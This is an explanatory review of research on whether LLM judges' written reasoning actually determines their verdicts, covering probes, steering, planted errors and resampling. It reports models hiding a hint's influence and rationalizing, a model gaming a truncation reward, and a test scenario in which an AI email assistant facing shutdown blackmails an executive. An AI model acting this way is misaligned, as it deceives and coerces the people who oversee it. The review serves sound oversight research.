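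A probe may also pick up the option that the model is about to mention. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied puzzles on which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate before the right one. Just before the wrong name appeared, a probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, close to chance. With Qwen3-8B on exam questions, however, the final answer was much easier to decode than the option about to be mentioned, and Han and colleagues could not say which of several differences between the two experiments explained the change.

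Truncation also cuts off the model's reasoning and forces an immediate answer, a situation the model would rarely meet otherwise. Caldarella and colleagues, for example, made their models continue from the line "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem." Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that such wording may push a model to commit when it would have kept deliberating.

Boppana and colleagues saw signs of this problem in smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In two of them, the accuracy of forced answers fell in the second half of the reasoning, even though the models had more reasoning to draw on by then. The researchers suggest that a model interrupted in the middle of a calculation may produce a plausible answer from whatever it was working on. A mismatch between the forced and final verdicts may therefore come from the interruption rather than a change of view.

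Cutting the reasoning also removes information, and a model trained to do well on the test can exploit this. In *CRoS* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for changing its answer after they truncated its reasoning. The model wrote about 350 tokens per question, compared with 1,890 for a model rewarded only for correct answers, and a smaller share of its steps were informative (41% against 52%). With so little useful reasoning, its answers were closer to guesses, which change easily wherever the tester makes the cut.

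## Altering the reasoning and checking whether the verdict follows

A grader that gives the same verdict with and without its reasons didn't need them to reach it, but different reasons might still have changed the verdict. To find out, a tester keeps the essays and instructions the same, edits the reasons, and lets the grader finish. If the reasons produce the verdict, editing them to favor the other essay should reverse it.

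Suppose the essay grader writes this before naming a winner:

1. I will compare the essays on structure and evidence.
2. The first essay has a clear thesis, and each paragraph builds on the last.
3. The second essay is harder to follow, but it cites four sources and the first cites only one.
4. In a short persuasive essay, structure matters more than the number of sources.
5. The first essay's one source does support its main claim.
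6. So the first essay is better.

The tester cuts sentence 6, because the grader could otherwise copy its verdict from it. Lanham and colleagues had the same problem in their 2023 study, because their model almost always stated its answer in the last few steps. When they reworded its reasoning, they therefore reworded only the beginning and let the model write the rest.

| Edit | Example | If the verdict stays the same | If the verdict changes |
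|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Reword sentences 1 to 5 | The exact wording doesn't matter | Wording or tone matters, or the rewording altered the meaning |
| Deletion | Remove sentence 4 | The grader didn't need the sentence, or it made the same point again later | The sentence contributed to the verdict |
| Inserted error | Make sentence 3 say that the first essay cites no sources | The grader gave the claim little weight, or it corrected the error | The grader used the claim, though it may not have needed the original one |
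| Opposite reasoning | Replace sentences 2 to 5 with a case for the second essay | The grader doesn't follow its written argument here | The grader can follow a written argument, though it may not have needed its own |
| Resampling | Have the grader write a different sentence 4 and continue, many times | Sentence 4 made little difference | Sentence 4 steered the grader towards its verdict |

Each edit needs a control in which the judge continues from the same point with nothing changed, since two continuations can reach different verdicts by chance. Most of these tests are impossible on many commercial judges. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) notes that a tester can put text into a model's reasoning only when running the model independently.

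### Rewording and deleting

Paraphrasing the reasoning seems like a natural control because it keeps the meaning. When Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning, accuracy barely changed on almost all tasks. This is evidence against the idea that the original model was hiding useful information in its choice of words.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) that paraphrase is less harmless in newer reasoning models. They took problems that all nine of their models could solve, altered the reasoning at one of five points, and sampled eight continuations each time. The models nearly always recovered from a wrong step, a false fact or a random Wikipedia paragraph. Paraphrase caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, though accuracy stayed high.

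The likely reason is that the reworded text had a more confident tone. The models normally expressed doubt in about 15% of sentences, but only 7% of sentences in the reworded text did, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Several wrote about 60% less than before. So if the grader's verdict changes after a paraphrase, the tester should check whether the paraphrase removed words that signal doubt, such as "but" or "wait".

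Deleting a single sentence often fails because the model restates it. Without sentence 4, the grader may still write two lines later that structure counts for more. Removing all the reasoning avoids this. Lanham and colleagues replaced it with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain of thought, and found no gain in accuracy over answering directly. So the benefit of reasoning did not come just from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Zaman and Srivastava use a single ellipsis because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

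How much a model's answers depend on its reasoning varies with its training. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared answers before and after reasoning, mostly on commonsense and analytical questions where reasoning seldom improves accuracy. Models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model changed their answers in 65% of cases. Ordinary chat models did so in 25% of cases and full reasoning models in 24%, although more of the reasoning models' changes were corrections. The chat models often ended up about as accurate as the models trained on a stronger model's output, even though they changed their answers much less often.

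The closest evidence for AI judges comes from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which compares judges told to explain first with judges told to give only a decision. On hard comparisons, Qwen3-30B became much less consistent without an explanation (a 52% degradation), while a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly. A school that finds its grader's explanations matter might find that they no longer do after it upgrades to a better model.

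### Planted errors

Lanham and colleagues also introduced the error test. They had a language model insert a mistake into one sentence of a chain of thought, then let the original model continue. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population owned a TV and 24% of those people owned at least four, so the answer was 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say the model often picked the nearest option in such cases, but here 7.2% was slightly nearer to 6%.

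The score for this test is the area over the curve, as in early answering. Scores ranged from 0.07 on easy science questions to 0.52 on algebra, and were higher than the early-answering scores on all eight question sets. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the model wrote a fresh continuation after each mistake. A planted mistake can also mislead a model that would have answered correctly with no reasoning.

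One way to misread the test is to take a changed verdict as proof that the grader's original reasoning determined its original verdict. A grader might pick the first essay when it gives no reasons, then switch after reading a planted statement, written as if it were the grader's own, that the first essay cites no sources. The switch shows only that planted text can change the verdict. Cox and colleagues describe the model as having to choose between the answer it knows and the reasoning in front of it. Some models follow the given reasoning less than others. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, a wrong first step hurt accuracy on hard math problems, but the largest Qwen3 model was unaffected.

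Silent repair can cause the opposite misreading. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors at the start of models' reasoning. In one example, the model carried the error 3 + 4 = 6 through to a conclusion of $20, then gave the correct final answer, $18, without mentioning the discrepancy. On grade-school math, three DeepSeek-R1 models silently repaired the error in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected 43% and silently repaired 20%.

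When no error was planted, the models' reasoning and answers nearly always agreed, even when both were wrong, although the answers alone would suggest that these models ignore their reasoning. Phan and colleagues report that a right answer followed wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of ordinary responses. Because most ordinary reasoning was correct, the more useful figure is how often wrong reasoning was followed by a right answer. Their results imply a rate of at most 11%, still far below the rate for planted errors. Part of the gap is expected, because a model's own errors tend to occur on problems it finds difficult.

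The essay grader could also make a silent repair. It still has both essays, so it can see the first essay's source, disregard the false sentence and choose as before. Reading the continuation would not reveal this repair, though it would reveal an open correction. In von Recum and colleagues' study, for example, one model wrote that the inserted paragraph was about slavery and the Civil War while its problem was about a two-digit number.

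Combining edits helps show whether the grader used its reasons. If deleting all the reasons leaves the verdict unchanged but planting an error changes it, the grader probably deferred to text it didn't need. If the verdict changes under both edits more often than in the control, the evidence that the grader used its reasons is much stronger.

### Replacing single steps

Changing one step at a time can show which parts of a chain of thought matter. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the models' activations to estimate when each had settled on the correct answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58% were steps where the model kept writing although its internal estimate was hardly changing.

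To test whether such steps mattered, Li and colleagues replaced the text of one step with text of the same length from an unrelated response. Across 1,733 cases, accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a neighboring or random step in the same response lowered accuracy by about 2 points. This difference supports their view that the steps were mostly filler, but even random steps were rarely essential, perhaps because the models could recover from the change.

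The result also varied by task. Replacing the supposed filler lowered performance by 8.8 points on a set of logic puzzles whose steps depend closely on each other. An essay grader's closing remarks may be filler, or the grade may depend on them.

Their other test is harder to interpret. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when the reasoning was cut at one of these steps than at a random step. But Li and colleagues had picked the step where the correct answer's internal probability was highest, so some advantage was built in. The gain over cutting at a neighboring step was 2.8 points. Their measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it would miss a model that settled early on a wrong one, the case that should worry a student most.

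### Removing what the model knows

Both misreadings of the error test arise because the edit changes the text but not the model's knowledge. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead. They took each sentence of its reasoning separately, adjusted the model's parameters to make that sentence less likely, and asked the question again without letting the model reason. If the answer changed, the model had apparently relied on that sentence's content.

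Tutek and colleagues used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning. In 22% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the questions, unlearning at least one sentence of the reasoning changed the answer. A model's stated reasons can therefore reflect the basis for its answer even when it would give the same answer without writing them. Early answering would suggest instead that the reasoning did nothing on these questions.

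Unlearning changed more answers than planted mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3-8B on science questions, unlearning changed 40% of answers and planted mistakes changed 16%.

Tutek and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, because a model that knows several routes to an answer may keep the answer after losing one. But unlearning can also have side effects. With Llama-3-8B, unlearning one sentence of reasoning from a set of science questions changed 1.7% of answers to the other questions in the set. A chain of thought has about five sentences, and the test counts a change caused by unlearning any of them, so side effects could account for about 8 of the 40 points (1 − 0.983⁵). On a set of yes-or-no questions, the same calculation gives 20 of 31 points. These are rough figures, because the calculation assumes that the changes are independent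 and some of the other questions may have needed the unlearned fact.

People were poor at spotting the sentences that mattered. Their ratings of how well a sentence supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning that sentence.

The method suits facts that a model learned in training. The school could not make its grader unlearn sentence 3, because the grader gets the number of sources from the essay it is reading. But the school might be able to weaken the general belief in sentence 4, that structure matters more than sources.

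### Letting the model write the replacement

Resampling avoids planted text. The school keeps sentences 1 to 4 and has the grader finish the reasoning 100 times. It then keeps only sentences 1 to 3, has the grader write a new sentence 4 and finish, again 100 times, and counts only the runs in which the new sentence means something different from the original. If the first essay wins 90% of the time with the original sentence and 60% without it, the sentence raised that essay's chances by 30 percentage points.

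In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used this method on 20 responses, half of them correct, that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave to difficult math problems. They measured a sentence's importance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For the school's example, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

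The most important sentences were those that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, for example by going back on an earlier step, whereas forced answering had ranked calculations highest. A calculation may immediately change the answer the model would give, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation inevitable. In the grader's transcript, the choice of criteria in sentence 1 could matter more than any of the later comparisons, even if a verdict forced right after it would be a guess.

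The method is expensive. The responses averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence with 100 continuations would take 14,400 continuations per response.

After a sentence is deleted from a model's reasoning, the model may make the same point again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled until the point no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning, and called the number of attempts the point's resilience. They applied this method to a test scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail him, and their reasoning may say that their own survival comes first.

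Those statements about survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed what the models did, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. In a choice between two options, that is like a probability moving from 50% to between 52% and 54%. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect. The survival statements look like stated reasons that had little influence on what the models did, although Macar and colleagues caution that the models' internal motives may differ from what they write.

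They also inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, either handwritten or borrowed from other responses, and the blackmail rate barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. So if a tester inserts a counterargument and the grader's verdict doesn't change, the reason may be that the counterargument didn't fit what the grader was writing.

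### A fixed answer or many small nudges

Macar and colleagues argue that a hidden cue often works by nudging a model's reasoning along the way, instead of fixing the answer at the start. They used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's hint raised the chance of a wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and had the model complete the response 100 times from its first sentence, 100 times from its first two sentences, and so on.

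The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the old reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. Across all the responses, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present, so the hint seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider.

This shows that the biased reasoning could carry the hint's influence, but it doesn't rule out that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. A grader that had already chosen the expert's essay would also write sentences in its favor, which could sway a grader that never saw the label. Picking responses that ended in the hinted answer also guarantees some rise, because reasoning tends to move towards the answer it ends in, with or without a hint.

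Two further checks would separate the accounts better:

- The tester can force a verdict before any reasoning, with the "expert" label present. If the label fixes the verdict at the start, the grader should already favor the expert's essay. If the label works through small nudges, much of the preference should appear only later.
- The tester can take reasoning that the grader wrote without the label and give it to the grader with the label present. A grader with a fixed verdict should still choose the expert's essay, while a nudged one should mostly follow the unbiased reasoning.

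Both accounts may be right about different models. The model in the hint experiment had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, like the small models in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study whose confidence in the cued answer rose as they reasoned. The full reasoning models there were confident from the start. Without separating out cues, Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output often became confident only at the very end, frequently on the last step. They take this as a sign that the whole chain of thought was necessary, but confidence may have risen then simply because the last step stated the answer.

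Of the cases Macar and colleagues studied, résumé screening is the closest to AI judging. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using résumés that were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. They generated 500 responses for each version and grouped similar sentences to see which remarks affected the decision. Calling a candidate overqualified made rejection more likely. Mentioning strengths unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often did too.

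The names changed how often such remarks appeared. In a regression comparing Black women with White men, differences in which remarks appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect on decisions. This fits the nudging account, since the name could affect the decision by making the model more or less likely to raise a point such as overqualification. But the estimate didn't come from resampling, so it could be much the same if the name first made the model more likely to reject the candidate and the model then generated objections to fit.

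## Reading the coming verdict from the model's internal activations

In the résumé experiment, a candidate's name may have inclined Qwen3-8B to reject her before it wrote any objection. If so, the numbers the model computes while reading the résumé may contain some trace of the rejection.

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer updates a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. Nobody can see a verdict just by looking at these numbers. Probes, such as the one described earlier that tracked DeepSeek-R1's answers, learn from examples which patterns in the activations go with which verdict.

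### Building a probe

The simplest probe uses only averages. The school runs its grader on several hundred pairs of essays and saves the activations from one layer at the last token of the prompt, when the grader has read both essays but written nothing. Once the grader finishes, the school sorts the saved activations by which essay the grader chose.

Suppose the model had only two activations instead of thousands. They average (3, 1) when the first essay went on to win and (1, 2) when the second did. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction w = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). A probe that uses this direction is called a difference-of-means probe.

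To score a new pair of essays with activations x, the school calculates the cosine similarity between x and w, which is (x · w) / (|x| |w|). The score is 1 when x and w point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For x = (2.5, 0.5), it is (5 − 0.5) / (√6.5 × √5), or about 0.79. For x = (1, 3), it is (2 − 3) / (√10 × √5), or about −0.14. The first essay in the pair is therefore more likely to win when x = (2.5, 0.5) than when x = (1, 3).

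A score means little by itself, so researchers usually report how well the scores rank the cases, and the standard measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen first-essay win scores higher than a randomly chosen second-essay win. If three first-essay wins score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and two second-essay wins score 0.5 and 0.1, the first-essay win scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A probe with no information gets about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The share of verdicts a probe predicts correctly depends on the cutoff the school picks, so an AUC of 0.9 doesn't mean that the probe is right 90% of the time.

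### Answers that can be predicted before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues built probes of this kind for five small chat models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports was plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers read the activations at that final colon. They used 500 questions per task to build the probes and another 500 to test them.

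Each cell below gives the probe's AUC, then the share of answers that changed when dots replaced the reasoning.

| Model | Anachronisms | Logical deduction | Social acceptability | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997, 4% | 0.688, 2% | 0.996, 2% | 0.924, 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999, 2% | 0.878, 20% | 0.996, 0% | 0.956, 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988, 14% | 0.707, 0% | 0.993, 2% | 0.808, 32% |
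| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996, 10% | 0.690, 0% | 0.998, 0% | 0.903, 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000, 6% | 0.778, 10% | 0.998, 0% | 0.961, 10% |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 cases. For all five models, it was lowest on logical deduction. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on that task, by an average of 9.7 percentage points across the models, though the gain on sports was nearly as large at 9.4. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the answers to logical deduction questions during the reasoning. The researchers chose the best layer for each probe using the test questions, which probably inflated the lower scores slightly.

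The probes were predicting the models' own answers, including the wrong ones. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right on only 67% of the anachronism questions after reasoning. A probe that detected only the correct answers would have had an AUC of about 0.7 on those questions, but the observed AUC was 0.988. The researchers also shuffled the options and sorted the answers by meaning, so the probes could not have been detecting a preference for option A or B. When the researchers translated the probe directions into words, they mostly got general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism questions. A probe may therefore be detecting that the model represents a statement as impossible, from which the answer follows.

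In some cells, one of the two numbers is high and the other is low. On sports questions, the probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.956, yet half of the answers changed when the reasoning was removed. Perhaps the activations already contained the athlete's sport, but the model had to write it down before it could use it. On logical deduction, the probes for the three smallest models did poorly, although those models kept at least 98% of their answers without reasoning. They may have worked out the answer from the question only when they had to give it, in which case they didn't use the written reasoning but hadn't committed to an answer early either. The probes may also have been too simple to find an answer that was already in the activations.

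### Pushing the answer

A probe can predict an answer from a pattern in the model's activations that doesn't influence that answer. Cox and colleagues tested for influence by steering the model. They multiplied the probe's direction by a chosen strength and added the result to the activations at every token the model wrote after the prompt. Adding the direction pushed the model towards "yes", and subtracting it pushed the model towards "no".

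Any large disturbance might change some answers by damaging the model, so they also pushed the activations in random directions of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's. Strong random pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as expected if the model were reduced to guessing between two options. Pushes along the probe's direction changed more answers for every model and task, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models, which random pushes affected less.

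The reasoning that accompanied the steered answers often had one of two faults:

- **Invented premises.** In one question, Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament. The steered model wrote that this "means Ada finished above Mel" and concluded that Ada could have come first. Another steered response described Lionel Messi as a basketball player.
- **True premises that don't support the conclusion.** One question said that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand. The steered model repeated this correctly, then answered that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

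The first pattern is close to what people usually mean by rationalizing. The false premise is the one required for the conclusion, and Cox and colleagues argue that a model that had merely broken down could not have produced it. The second pattern suggests that the push affected the answer without going through the written reasoning.

The researchers had GPT-5-mini classify the steered responses. In a random sample of 200, it labeled 47 as having only invented premises, 40 as having only unsupported conclusions, and 108 as having both faults. It labeled the other five sound, presumably by mistake, since every answer was wrong. Responses with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger. Much of the steered reasoning was therefore incoherent, and some of the changed answers may reflect damage from the steering.

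Cox and colleagues also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer. In the limes example, the push may have changed the last few words directly, without any earlier commitment to an answer. They suggest stopping the push just before the answer to test whether its effect on the reasoning is enough to change the answer.

The method worked much less well on GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried. The probe's AUC was lower on every task except anachronisms, where it still exceeded 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect even on anachronisms, so the probe could predict the answer from a direction that had no detectable influence on it. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on what they write. Alternatively, the early signal that affects the answer may have been somewhere the researchers did not steer.

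### Telling a swayed answer from an independent one

Suppose a grader picks the essay labeled "expert". It may have done so because of the label, or it might have picked that essay anyway. The school could find out by swapping the labels and running the grader a second time. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked whether activations from a single run could distinguish the two cases.

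They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer already filled in as the model's own, or a tag in the question's metadata, and the researchers hinted at every option in turn. They then labeled each hinted response by comparing it with the answer the model gave without a hint. For a hint at option B, the labels work like this:

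| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B |
| Resistant | A | A |
| Aligned | B | B |

A resistant answer is easy to recognize because it ignores the hint. Motivated and aligned answers both match the hint, so a reader can distinguish them only by the rest of the text, if at all. Mirtaheri and Belkin removed responses to the expert and metadata hints that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They then compared their probes with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that was given an explanation of how the researchers had planted the hint, read each complete response, and rated how likely the hint was to have determined the answer.

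Probes on activations from before any reasoning separated motivated from aligned answers about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the full text. Probes on activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for Llama 3.1 8B. The early probes distinguished motivated answers from all others, including resistant ones, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, which is well above chance but too low to show that any single answer was motivated.

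The probes had one advantage in this comparison. The researchers trained each probe on hundreds or thousands of labeled questions with the same kind of hint as in the test, while GPT-5-nano had only its instructions. An auditor who doesn't yet know which cue sways a grader would have no such examples.

It is also unclear whether the probes detected the hint's influence. An answer that matches the hint counts as motivated if the model would have chosen a different answer without the hint. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting only that the hinted option isn't the one the model would prefer on its own. This would still help catch verdicts swayed by hints, but it wouldn't show that the model had committed to the hinted answer before reasoning.

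A different probe would suit the school's question better. The school could train it to predict verdicts on pairs of essays with no labels, then add an "expert" label to one essay and measure how far the probe's score moves before the grader writes anything. A large shift towards that essay would suggest that the grader commits early rather than being nudged gradually.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named, using activations from different points in responses that never mentioned the hint. In a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, on general knowledge questions where the hint was an expert's suggestion, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

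The hint could still have mattered during the dip in the middle, because it stays in the prompt, where the model can draw on it at any token, while the probe uses the activations at only one. The researchers could recover the hinted option even when the model had given a different answer, so the rise at the end doesn't just reflect the final answer. A hint can therefore be easy to read from the activations without having determined the answer.

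### Forecasts that change without new reasons

Forecasting involves judgments that no calculation can settle. The earlier forced-answer results from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions about news events. Its stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning (a correlation of 0.90 across questions). When its forced answer was wrong, reasoning led it to the right answer only 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

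This came from a lack of information, though it looks like stubbornness. The right answer was usually missing from all the candidates the model rated likely before reasoning, and longer reasoning could not supply the missing information. About a third of the forced answers differed from the usual reasoned ones, so not every forecast was settled early.

The probes in the study use the activations of a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to predict whether a forecast will turn out to be correct. Their AUC was already about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, and it was roughly the same late in the reasoning. This is evidence that the model's chance of being right was largely set by the end of the prompt. It doesn't show that the model had already picked its answer, because a probe can detect that a question is easy without detecting what the answer will be.

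The researchers then removed one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these 107 cases.

The researchers go too far in calling the probe a lie detector. The stated probability and the probe both estimate the chance that the forecast is right, so they should move together with or without any concealment. Each stated probability was also an average of only three responses, so some of the five-point moves were probably chance, and the reasoning would not need to change in those cases. The experiment does show that the wording of the reasoning was a poor guide to changes in the forecast. Across all the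 article removals, its correlation with the size of the change was only 0.22.

Fabricated evidence had a more visible effect. When the researchers inserted a misleading article, the model adopted and openly cited it on 81% of questions, and adopted it without citing it on 2.5%.

### Depth in the network and time in the deliberation

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) is the largest study of activations in AI judges, covering 64 open models. Fifty of them compared pairs of answers from a benchmark designed so that the better-looking answer is the worse one. Their verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing. A probe trained to predict the human labels from the same judges' activations agreed with those labels 84.6% of the time.

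Answer length can explain most of that gap. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on this benchmark, so a probe could do well by detecting length. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained some information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect.

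Cox and colleagues' probes predict what the model will say, but this one predicts what people preferred, so it can't show that a judge settled its verdict early. Mukherjee and Sitaram have evidence that information can be decoded from the activations and that changing the activations changes the verdict. They distinguish these findings from the claim that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict, which they say remains open.

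For the second claim, the researchers ran each judge on a pair of answers and again with the answers swapped. They copied one layer's activations from the swapped run into the original run, at the token where the judge gives its verdict, and checked whether the verdict changed. In the median judge, copying first changed most verdicts at 58% of the way through the layers, and the verdict could first be read directly from the activations at 91%. Copying changed most verdicts at an earlier layer than the verdict became readable in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. The 58% figure is approximate because the researchers tried ten depths on 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

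The 58% figure measures depth, which is how far the computation of a single token has gone through the layers. It doesn't measure time, meaning how many tokens the judge has written, so it doesn't show that the judge decides a little over halfway through its deliberation. A grader that writes four paragraphs goes through all the layers for every token in them, and then once more for the token that names the winner. If its verdict becomes fixed at 58% of the depth during that last pass, it may still have depended on all four paragraphs. Evidence of early commitment has to come from activations at an earlier token, such as the colon that Cox and colleagues used. Mukherjee and Sitaram list a figure of about 0.80 for commitment before the chain of thought, but they don't explain how they measured it, so it is weak evidence.

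Their interventions are more informative about cues. They identified a small set of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that accounted for part of the judges' position bias. Disabling the most important heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%. Disabling heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced position bias on others, by 51%. This traces an unstated cue to a mechanism inside the judge, which reading rationales could not do.

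Reading activations had a large advantage on tasks where answer length strongly predicted the human label, but almost none on other tasks. When judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, as many AI graders do, the probe did no better than the judges' own scores. Probes also generally failed to transfer between benchmarks unless the researchers trained them on several together.

### First guesses and hard questions

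A probe that predicts the verdict better than chance before the reasoning starts could be detecting an early guess that the model will go on to check and may drop. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that early activations contain a rough hint of the final answer, based on pattern matching, while the precise answer appears near the end of the reasoning. On a task that required counting digits, the probability of the final answer stayed flat until the model had counted them all.

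Scalena and colleagues trained probes to classify, at each step of the reasoning, whether the model had no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. On competition math, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B detected the arrival of the final answer within two steps in 92% of cases and flagged it too early in 6%. The probe for Gemma 4 detected 62% and missed 25% entirely, although it detected nearly all of them on the other question sets. Testers can train such a probe, but they need forced answers to label the training examples.

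It is harder to rule out that a probe is detecting how difficult the case is. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), four small judge models compared pairs of answers and wrote brief reasoning and a confidence score before giving a verdict. A probe on the activations just before the verdict predicted whether swapping the order of the answers would change the winner, with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.85 depending on the judge. That was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than a prediction based on the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of the two verdicts, the lengths of the answers and the judge's choice.

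Unlike Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes for human preferences, these probes also worked on a second benchmark without retraining, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.85. The school could use such a probe to pick out the essays worth grading again in the other order. But the probe may have been detecting that two answers were hard to tell apart, which makes any small influence more likely to decide the verdict. The judges were right only about half the time on pairs where order changed the winner, compared with 60% to 69% on the rest. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't cover every measure of difficulty. Since the judges had already written their reasoning, the result doesn't show when they reached their verdicts.

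The school could have teachers rate how close each pair is to a tie, then check whether a probe still predicts the grader's verdict or sensitivity to order among pairs with the same rating.

All of these methods require access to the model's weights. A school that rents a commercial grader sees only text, and perhaps some probabilities, so it can't build a probe or steer the model. It could study an open model instead, but the findings may not carry over. Cox and colleagues got strong steering effects in chat models of up to 9 billion parameters and almost none in a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, using the same questions and method. Mirtaheri and Belkin's models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Shaik and colleagues' had 1.7 to 8 billion. Mukherjee and Sitaram included a few judges with 70 to 405 billion parameters, but only read their activations, because intervening on them would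 have taken too much memory.

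## Checking written reasons against the verdict and across cases

A school that rents its grader can still check whether the grader's written reasons support its verdict, and whether its reasoning is consistent from one case to the next.

### Hiding the verdict

In the hidden-verdict check, the school deletes the verdict from a rationale and gives the rest to a second reader, a person or another model. The reader guesses which essay won or answers "can't tell". If the reader guesses wrong or can't tell, the stated reasons probably didn't decide the verdict, or the grader left out the reason that did.

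A correct guess of the hidden verdict is weaker evidence than a wrong one, because a grader's rationale will fit its verdict whether it weighed its reasons first or chose first and argued afterwards. *TRACE* (2025) describes a system in which one model scores how reliable a statement is, and a second model receives the score and writes the justification. When the developers altered the score before passing it on, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, the justification fit the altered score in nearly nine out of ten cases. They wanted the second model to follow the score, but such justifications would pass the hidden-verdict check even though the model that wrote them had no part in the scoring.

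Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, ran the check on ordinary rationales. Twelve AI judges and a group of human annotators compared the same pairs of responses on qualities such as relevance and truthfulness, and the AI judges wrote their reasons before each verdict. Other people then read 390 of the AI judges' rationales without seeing the responses. When a judge had disagreed with the human annotator, these readers recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the annotator's from 2%. The judges evidently argued clearly for verdicts that the annotators rejected.

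An automatic reader, which was less accurate than the human ones, recovered about 72% of all verdicts on average across the twelve judges, and 66% of those that disagreed with the annotators. Reasons that fit a verdict are therefore very weak evidence that it is correct.

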